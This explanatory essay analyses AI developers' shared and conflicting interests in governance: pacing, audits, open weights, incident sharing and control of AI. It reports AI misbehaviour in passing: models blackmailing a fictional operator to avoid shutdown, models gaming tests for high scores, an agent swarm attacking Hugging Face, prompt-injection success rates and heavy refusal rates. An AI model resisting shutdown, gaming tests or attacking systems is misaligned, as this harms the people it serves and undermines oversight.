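# What AI developers can agree on: shared and conflicting interests in AI governance

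## Who are the developers, and what does each have at stake?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and promises people use to try to steer how companies build and use AI systems. Much of it depends on a small number of firms. A *developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks. A *frontier developer* trains the most capable ones. Legislatures can write rules for these companies, but what the companies would accept matters a good deal, because they have the models and many of the people who understand them, and so far they decide how fast to go.

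Several developers have recently asked for limits on themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on 30 November 2026. The text of the column, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), describes three different requests that are less strict than this suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a law with audits and a waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, a principle that is hard to oppose but sets no specific limit.

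A *common commitment* is a promise or rule that several developers accept together, from a voluntary pledge to a law that binds them all. How hard it is to reach one depends partly on the aim behind it. A *shared aim* is an outcome that every developer would rather have than not, such as preventing anyone from using its models to start a pandemic. A *redistributive aim* is an outcome that makes some developers better off at the expense of others, or moves wealth or power between developers and the public. One measure can serve both kinds of aim, as when an audit rule prevents accidents and also burdens small competitors.

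Developers who share an aim can still fail to commit to it. In an *enforcement problem*, they would all gain if everyone kept a promise, but each gains by breaking it. In a *bargaining problem*, they all prefer some agreement to none but disagree about which one.

### How each group earns its money

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. Customers send tasks over the internet and pay for the results, but never receive the model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021, now has higher sales than OpenAI. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter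 revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and commitments to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

OpenAI is under more financial pressure. It ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. That figure projects a year's revenue from subscriptions and recent usage, so it isn't exactly comparable with Anthropic's quarterly accounts. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic and has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. It also competes with Anthropic for business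 customers, who now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (2026). OpenAI hopes to list its own shares in the first half of 2027.

The two developers each have more than $130 billion in reserve, so a delay of a few weeks will not put either out of business. A slowdown that set back their growth by a year or two would probably put them at risk, because both have ordered computers on the assumption that sales will keep rising steeply.

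Google and Microsoft train models too, but they also have older and broader businesses in advertising, software and cloud computing. Google is also close to the front of the AI race. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they also sell it computing power and own shares in it. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), a summary of the document that Anthropic filed before its listing, lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft among its suppliers of computing power and puts its expected spending with Google at up to $114.5 billion through 2033. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, bought more shares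 in a private sale alongside the listing. A rule that hurt Anthropic would therefore help Google as a competitor but hurt it as a supplier and shareholder.

Meta and xAI are trying to catch up with the leading developers. Meta earns most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so it can profit from AI without selling access to a model. It has published the parameters of many of its models for anyone to use. Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own public offering in June. SpaceX, too, earns money from a competitor, Anthropic, which expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI and Nvidia.

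Nvidia sells the chips on which most of these companies train and run their models. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centers. More than half of that data-center revenue came from "hyperscale" customers, the companies that run the largest data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) puts Nvidia's investments in other companies at $109.7 billion. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where people publish and download open models. It gains when more people train more models, and it has less at stake in which of them wins.

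The remaining companies make *open weights* central to their business, meaning that they publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. The best known are Mistral, in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, in China. A company cannot easily charge for something that anyone may copy, so they earn money from hosting, support and customized versions. Alibaba also earns it from a large cloud and shopping business, which the models help bring customers to. These companies are not far behind the leading developers. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, though he has reasons to stress how close the race is.

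### What four measures would do to them

In an outside audit, independent assessors test a company's models and check its safety practices. The most intrusive version is the *embedded evaluator*, who works inside the developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators, as Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Musk would prefer to give competitors a week or two to review each other's new models. An audit costs about the same however much a company sells, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects that "big labs can absorb" such fixed costs while makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei's draft law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That limit partly answers Sacks's objection,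 though how fully depends on which companies the law counts as frontier.

Slower development, or *pacing*, means building AI capabilities more slowly than a company could, so that safety work can keep up. How much a company would lose by slowing down depends heavily on its rank. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead and a company in third or fifth place stays behind, so they will view pacing differently. Amodei (2026) took the leader's side in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that opened the current argument, writing that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, replied that preserving a commercial advantage "is not a safety objective", and Nikesh Arora of the security firm Palo Alto Networks warned that industry-wide coordination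 could give open-source AI an advantage (both reported in Asianet Newsable, 2026).

Limits on open weights would restrict what developers may publish, and limits on chip sales would restrict exports, chiefly to China. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei has publicly backed three American bills to tighten controls on chip exports. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecasts already assume no revenue from data-center computing in China. A tighter rule would therefore hurt Nvidia mainly by reducing its chance of regaining those sales.

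In the table, a dagger (†) marks an inference from how a group earns its money. Entries without one rest on the named source.

| Group | Outside audits | Slower development | Limits on open weights | Limits on chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Little to lose: both have already promised inside access, as Huamani reports. A gain if rivals must match it.† | Lose sales growth that their computing bills require.† The one in front keeps its lead if all slow together.† | Gain: fewer free substitutes for what they sell.† | Gain: weaker Chinese competitors.† |
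| Google and Microsoft | Small loss, spread over large businesses.† | Lose cloud sales to other developers, but have other income.† | Mixed: less competition for their models, fewer open models to host.† | Small effect, perhaps a gain if more chips stay at home.† |
| Meta and xAI | Lose some control over their own decisions.† | Lose the chance to catch up.† xAI also risks computing sales to Anthropic.† | Meta loses a way to compete; xAI loses less.† | Small gain against Chinese competitors.† |
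| Nvidia | Little direct effect.† | Loses chip orders.† | Loses buyers outside the big companies, and some of the value of Hugging Face.† | Loses a possible return to China; Mint reports that its outlook already leaves China out. |
| Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Lose most in proportion to sales, if the rule covers them.† | Gain time to catch up if only the leaders slow.† | Lose the core of what they offer.† | DeepSeek and Alibaba lose; Mistral may gain.† |

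Nearly every entry has a dagger, and several could turn out to be wrong. For instance, customers might pay more for audited models, which would make audits profitable for the companies that undergo them. The groups are also less uniform than the table suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI share a business model, but freezing the current ranking would benefit whichever company is ahead more than the other.

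### Different interests or different beliefs

Two companies that disagree about a rule may want different things, or they may want the same thing and judge the risk differently. If their interests conflict, they would still disagree even if they accepted all the same facts about AI risk, because the rule would help one and hurt the other. Compensation or a change in the terms can settle that kind of disagreement. If they differ only in what they believe about the risk, they need evidence, because agreeing on the facts would end the disagreement and no payment will satisfy a company that sincerely expects disaster.

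President Trump gives a clear example of a position that comes from belief rather than interest. He has called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax", and someone who thinks so will reject a burdensome precaution whatever he stands to gain. In most cases, belief is harder to separate from interest. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in September that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Perhaps he believed it, but one would also expect the head of a company that sold the chips to say so. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a similar case, argues that every developer already has the incentive, and faces enough legal liability, to train its models safely. Evidence could in principle settle that claim about incentives, but the claim also suits a company that does not want its rivals to set its pace.

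When interest and belief point the same way, a statement cannot separate them. One has to look for cases where they pull apart. The employees are one such case. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, according to reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite, and some want to stop training new ones. Many of these people own shares in their employer, and halting new models would probably make the shares worth less, so self-interest is a poor explanation of their view. (The reporting gives no count, so nobody should take it for a majority.)

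Sacrifices by the company itself are the next best evidence. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) grants that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice, but adds that at other times it doesn't. The six-week delay is a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than it looks, because OpenAI had recently delayed work as well.

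One also has to know why a company delayed. OpenAI has put off its public listing, reportedly for commercial reasons, though an outsider might take this for restraint because its leaders are asking for limits on AI. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. By December the company had cut its fundraising targets because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

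Timing gives some evidence of whether a company's position comes from belief or commercial interest. If the company changes its position when new evidence arrives and its business has not changed, belief is the likelier cause. Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, but that he changed his mind because AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. Both are evidence about risk. But over the same three years Anthropic went from trailing OpenAI to outselling it, so a purely commercial explanation fits the timing as well.

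Google and Meta have similar businesses, both relying largely on advertising, yet Hassabis called the direction of Amodei's September plan correct and Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. The difference might come from their beliefs, from Google's stronger position in the AI race, or from its $100 billion stake in Anthropic.

A company's stated position, taken alone, is weak evidence of its interest, because executives risk little by making a statement and choose their words for an audience. Hock Tan, who runs the chip company Broadcom, said that the slowdown debate had changed his long-term outlook "not in the least", but Broadcom's shares fell 4.8 percent that Monday while those of CrowdStrike, a security firm, rose nearly 14 percent. Investors were betting money on who would lose from slower development, and at least in the short run they disagreed with Tan. Share prices are noisy,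 though. Anthropic's rose more than 10 percent on the day Amodei announced his delay and asked for a law, but they were recovering from a slide the week before, so the rise is almost no evidence of whether investors liked the idea.

Sounding careful can be good for business. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became interested in the practice when candidates who had turned them down told them this. If a reputation for safety attracts scarce engineers, a company has a selfish reason to speak up for safety, so its doing so doesn't show that safety is against its interest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". He may well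 mean it, but new shareholders and worried customers were also listening.

A company's position can also change with its leadership. Huang resigned on 12 November over personal conduct, and Nvidia's next chief executive may talk about regulation differently, though the company will still be selling the same chips.

A proposal can serve the developer's interests and still be sincere and worth adopting. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a hostile reading of Amodei's first essay, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but finds that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic. Karpf's best evidence is Amodei's conduct. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". That shows a limit to what Amodei would give up, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger or that his proposals are bad.

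## Which safety aims do nearly all developers share?

Developers say they share five safety aims: preventing the use of AI for biological weapons and large cyberattacks, avoiding a disaster that turns the public against the whole industry, protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, learning from each other's incidents, and keeping control of AI. These are listed roughly by how firmly developers share them, from real agreement to agreement mostly in words.

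Each aim's rank depends on how many companies want it, what they have spent or given up for it, and whether they would still want it if they thought the danger was small. The last test is needed because some companies' leaders do think the danger is small. Jensen Huang, while he still ran Nvidia, told a conference in September that the fear of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia probably doesn't firmly share any aim that only makes sense if Huang is wrong. The ranking is a judgement, and the three aims in the middle could reasonably change places.

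### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

A developer has ordinary reasons to stop people from using its models to start a pandemic. The victims would include its own customers and staff, and courts and legislators would hold the developer responsible first. Refusing such requests also loses it little revenue, since hardly any paying customer needs help making a pathogen. Refusing to help with cyberattacks is harder, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find security holes, and defenders pay for it.

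Developers do much of their joint work on these dangers through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, after showing that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of working on safety, as the Forum requires. The Forum's *Membership* page has listed all six companies, but by August 2026 the Forum's home page named only the four founders, so Amazon and Meta may have left. Neither list includes xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

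The Forum brings biosafety experts together every two months. In May 2025, it described an "emerging industry consensus" on a biosafety threshold, the level of biological capability at which a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. The Forum also supports a $12 million research fund, paid for by its founders and several philanthropies. One grant went to the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

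These are useful, but they cost the members little. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. Anthropic alone takes in that much in under half an hour at its latest quarterly revenue rate. Members also lend their own experts, so the budget understates their effort, but the sacrifice is still not large.

Nvidia's conduct is better evidence that the aim is widely shared, because Huang was openly suspicious of the other companies' warnings. In September he argued that AI labs were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. The Indian Express quoted him as asking: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Yet Nvidia had already started the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of nearly 40 companies, to build free tools against AI-powered cyberattacks. Microsoft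 and xAI's parent, SpaceX, were founding members, though Meta was not. The alliance also helps Nvidia commercially, because it promotes open-weight models. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's New AI Security Alliance Unites Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM* relays Nvidia's account of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Nvidia, closed models had trouble telling the investigators from the attackers, so Hugging Face used an open model to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

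Companies that agree on this aim still disagree about what it requires. A developer that keeps its model weights private can block a dangerous user and fix a safeguard after someone gets around it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards.

Open models also seem easier to hijack. The testing company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that models had to read, and found open models generally more vulnerable than closed ones, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The attacks succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against one of Nvidia's models and 2.3 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is one company's test, and it measures whether an attacker can take over a model, not whether the model would help build a weapon. Nvidia is also working on the problem, and has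 developed 12 safety tests with Gray Swan.

### A disaster that turns the public against the industry

A *common hazard* is the risk of a disaster that would hurt every developer, whoever caused it. If an AI system killed thousands of people, frightened voters would probably demand limits on all AI companies, not just the one that trained it. Even a developer with no beliefs about superintelligence can want to avoid this.

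OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* made this argument in 2019, calling it "shared downside" and comparing it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After the accident, the nuclear power companies created and paid for a private regulator, which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. The paper also pointed out that airlines benefit commercially when governments are strict about safety, because people are then willing to fly.

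OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now trying to build something similar. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in mid-September that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Their talks about a standards body began before Dario Amodei published his first pacing essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who proposed in July that a mostly industry-funded organization should test the most powerful models before release.

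*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives more detail, relying on reports from unnamed people. The three companies based their plan on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has explained how it would punish a company that ignored them. The companies first wanted federal oversight, and went ahead without it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. As of September, they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

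Other companies share the aim but distrust this way of pursuing it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel". But he also wrote that AI needs guardrails and that this "is not the dispute and never has been".

Developers also disagree about what would turn the public against them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly fear an accident. Huang called the warnings themselves "irresponsible", and a company that agrees with him might protect the industry's reputation by asking its rivals to stop frightening people. A company could also avoid a backlash, at least for a while, by hiding its accidents. So although almost all developers want to avoid a backlash, this doesn't commit them to any particular safety measure.

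Developers only partly share the risk of smaller accidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state did not sue the whole industry, and a competitor may even win customers when one company gets into trouble. Developers fully share the risk only when the disaster is very large.

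### Theft of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the result of an extremely expensive training run without paying for it, and can then remove the safeguards. A company that sells access to a closed model therefore protects its weights without waiting for an agreement. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Meta has acquired the same interest more recently, because it used to publish its models' weights but did not do so for the Muse models it began releasing in April.

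Companies that publish their model weights have much less to protect from theft. They may want to keep an unfinished model secret, but anyone can download it after release. Developers also care more about protecting their own weights than a competitor's. A developer would be alarmed if terrorists stole a rival's model, but perhaps less so if the thief were a company that only wanted to catch up.

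The mixture of motives is clearest in the response to a related practice, adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of someone else's model without permission. The weights never leave the original developer, but the copy can become nearly as good. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese companies that do this, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They warn that a copy may lack the safety limits that stop users from making a deadly pathogen. But US officials also estimate that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, so the three companies would probably have cooperated even if the copies had been safe. Competitors and customers gain most of what those developers lose.

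### Learning from each other's incidents

When a company reports that its model misbehaved, other developers can learn what might go wrong with theirs without suffering the accident. But the reporting company bears most of the harm, since the report embarrasses it and may give a plaintiff evidence. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) explains why markets tend to provide too little safety of this kind. A public good is available to everyone and one person's use leaves no less for the next, so each company can wait for others to provide it. Incident reports fit this description well because rivals can learn from a report without filing one themselves, so developers would all like to receive more reports than they send.

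The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards); threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them; and worrying capabilities, such as helping with weapons or acting autonomously. In February 2026, the forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including whole collections of jailbreaks. It gave no count, so the exchanges could be frequent or rare.

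Companies will probably find it easier to share information about jailbreaks than about models that escape from test environments. Jailbreaks are attacks by outsiders, so a company can report one without looking negligent, whereas an escape is the company's own failure. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has asked for clearer legal protections for companies that share information, which suggests that some are withholding it for fear of the consequences. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff may help a little. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, though none of these categories clearly covers a model that disobeys its developer. Kitson relays a report that Congress has added the bill to a defence bill.

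The Forum's agreement is also closed to outsiders, although the Forum intends to try sharing information with other frontier developers. The information is what economists call a club good, because sharing it doesn't use it up but members can exclude others, including small developers that may need it most.

Nvidia's alliance has proposed a wider exchange with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI*, the exchange would confidentially collect security incidents and near misses, warn affected organizations, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations. Near misses matter because they are much more common than disasters and offer similar lessons. Although some of the alliance's more than 120 members, such as Microsoft, also belong to the Forum, a report sent to one exchange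 may never reach the companies in the other.

Some discoveries are easier to disclose than others. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but according to Ya Libnan's reprint, it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Anthropic was right to disclose the attack, but doing so also showed customers how capable its models are, which reporting an embarrassing accident would not have done.

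### Keeping control of AI

A developer loses control of an AI system when the system does something the developer doesn't want and can't stop. In the worst case this would kill everyone, including the developer's shareholders, so preventing this looks like the easiest aim for developers to share.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and senior people at Microsoft signed it, but the leaders of Meta and Nvidia did not. The statement proposed no specific measures and committed its signatories to nothing, so it is evidence of little beyond what they were willing to say in 2023.

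In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including work on biological weapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down. OpenAI found that Claude models resisted some jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did. On questions designed to provoke false answers, Claude refused up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

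The exercise showed that rivals could inspect each other and publish unflattering results, but it did not become routine. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies came close to a further deal to test each other's models. The deal fell through at the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

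OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted on this aim. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators and promised them access to unreleased models, source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

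Elsewhere the evidence is weaker, even though Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Hassabis also backed Amodei. Gray Swan measured how often models exploit a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating on a test is a mild form of disobedience, and Flash is not Google's most capable model, so these numbers don't measure the risk of catastrophe. But one would expect models from Musk's and Hassabis's companies to do what they are asked more reliably than this.

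Meta is a harder case, because Mark Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown yet wrote that Meta held back Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" without first asking others to do the same. If that is true, Meta waited longer than Anthropic has so far. But Daily Sabah's *Meta claims reaching AI 'frontier' with release of 2 new models* cites a New York Times report that Zuckerberg sped up Muse's launch because a competing app had become popular.

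Meta's delay makes sense even without a fear of extinction. Muse is an agent that can shop and book reservations, and nobody will pay for one that buys the wrong things or gives away passwords. All developers want this kind of control because their products don't work without it. They differ in their willingness to give up capability now to avoid losing control of a much more powerful system later. Huang saw no scientific basis for fearing that loss of control, so he would have considered the sacrifice a waste. The principle that humans must always control AI covers both kinds of control, which is one reason so many people can endorse it.

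### Aims that developers share and the public may not

Developers can also agree on policies that hurt the public. A legal cap on accident damages would save every developer money and leave victims to bear the rest of the loss. It would also weaken both the aims above and Zuckerberg's appeal to legal liability, since selfish companies are careful partly because they fear paying damages.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google both urged the US government to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted work. This would save them money they might otherwise pay to authors and publishers.

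Amodei has asked for relief from antitrust law so that frontier developers can coordinate on pacing, while Altman and Lehane have argued that safety work need not wait for it. Such relief could help the public if companies used it to delay releases and make their models safer. But they might also use the same meetings to avoid competing on price, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. Banks and Schiff propose an exemption only for sharing data about threats, which would not protect agreements to delay releases or limit price competition.

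## Which aims shift money or power from some developers to others?

A legal cap on accident damages would move money from victims to developers. Every developer would gain from it, so developers could agree on it more easily than on a ban on open-weight models, which would move money mostly from one group of developers to another.

Transfers of money or power from some developers to others divide them, because some gain what others lose. Developers can unite over transfers between themselves and everyone else, which they will support if they receive the money or power and oppose if they have to give it up. Many policies involve both kinds of transfer.

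### How a free model lowers the price of a closed one

The main example is the dispute over open weights. A company that sells access to a closed model has to charge enough to cover both the computing behind each answer and the training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable computers can run the model and sell its answers. These companies compete with each other and didn't pay for the training, so the price falls towards the cost of the computing.

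A closed developer can still charge extra for a better model, but no more than the improvement is worth to the customer. Suppose a task costs 10 cents on an open model, and a customer would pay 15 cents extra for a closed model's better answer. The closed developer can charge at most 25 cents, even if the customer would have paid a dollar with no alternative. If the next open model is nearly as good as the closed one, the customer will pay less than 15 cents extra, however much the closed developer spent on training.

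Customers can also divide their work between models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many other companies signed, recommends using frontier models for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialized models for everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic would then keep the difficult tasks but lose much of the routine work, and they probably need the revenue from that work to pay for the computing they have ordered.

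Companies that don't depend on selling AI models for their income gain when the price of models falls. Nvidia and Microsoft rely on open models to increase demand for their chips and cloud services, according to The Indian Express' *Silicon Valley splits over closing the borders to Chinese AI*. Meta loses less than OpenAI would by giving a model away because it has income from advertising.

Some customers have also joined this side. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which builds data systems for governments and companies. AI Central's *Cui Bono* recounts that he complained in July that charging for AI by the token, a fragment of text, had "gone completely wrong". Palantir was also selling an alternative, since it had just expanded a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US government agencies.

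A developer's rank should also affect its view of open weights. The leader gives up a lot of revenue by publishing its best model, but a developer in fifth place couldn't have charged much for its model anyway, and publishing it takes customers from the companies ahead. So a developer will probably like open weights less as it catches up.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta has changed its position on releasing model weights often enough to test this. In 2023 it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, saying it wanted to prevent misuse. Somebody leaked them a week later, as *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts. Meta then published its Llama models openly until 2025, when Llama 4 was poorly received. It formed an expensive new team to catch up and kept the team's first Muse models closed.

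Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish those of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2, in the coming weeks, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing for spreading AI widely. He wrote that if a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, everyone else will be worse off.

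This history only partly fits the prediction. Meta closed its models after a failure, not a success, though it had also begun spending much more on them and had more to earn back. It returned to open weights while it was still behind and businesses were looking to cut their AI bills. Changes in Meta's business explain this sequence better than changes in its beliefs. Zuckerberg may well be sincere in his concern about concentrated power, but the danger was no smaller in April, when Meta kept Muse closed.

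### The July letter

In July the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, had just released open models that rivaled the best American ones. Five people told The Indian Express that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied officials with concerns about such models. The newspaper's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that American startups then wrote to the White House to oppose a ban, arguing that it could weaken them and create a monopoly.

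Two days later, on 24 July, 25 companies published the open letter. Microsoft organized it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called open source "essential to a healthy AI ecosystem". Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, promoted the letter in his first post on X, writing that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Meta and Mistral signed, though Mistral had a strong commercial reason to, because its business depends on open models.

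Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This was nearly true, although Meta's best model was closed at the time. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend, even though both sell mostly closed models. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

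OpenAI's signature is surprising, because OpenAI would gain from limits on free substitutes. It may have signed because it had to give up very little. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" on open models, but they accept that governments may act against unlawful copying of closed ones, which is OpenAI's main complaint about Chinese developers. Officials also seemed more likely to consider Chinese models one at a time than to ban them all. Signing probably also spared OpenAI the accusations of self-interest that Anthropic was facing.

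Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance is building free security tools. Its members contribute research, code and models, and neither OpenAI nor Google joined at its launch, according to Shivam in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*.

In Anthropic's position, published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using open models would do little for safety, because the ban would be unlikely to cover terrorists. He granted that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal. He asked instead for limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

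AI Central replies that these proposals match Anthropic's commercial position. This is clearly true of the first two, which would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The third, mandatory testing, would apply the same rules to open and closed models, but open models could find it harder to pass. If a tester found that a model could help make a biological weapon, a closed developer could add safeguards and might then pass. An open developer's safeguards would count for less because users can remove them. If a government could stop the release of models that fail, as Amodei proposed in June, mandatory tests might effectively ban the most capable open models.

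A model that dangerous perhaps shouldn't be public, so that isn't a reason to reject the tests. Amodei says the question should be left to testing, and that new training methods may make open models safer. He would also exempt less capable models. A post archived by The Code, apparently from someone at Anthropic, argues that strict rules for only the best models would help challengers, including open ones, and hurt the frontier developers. This would be true of open models if they stayed behind, but one that caught up would face the same rules with fewer ways to meet them.

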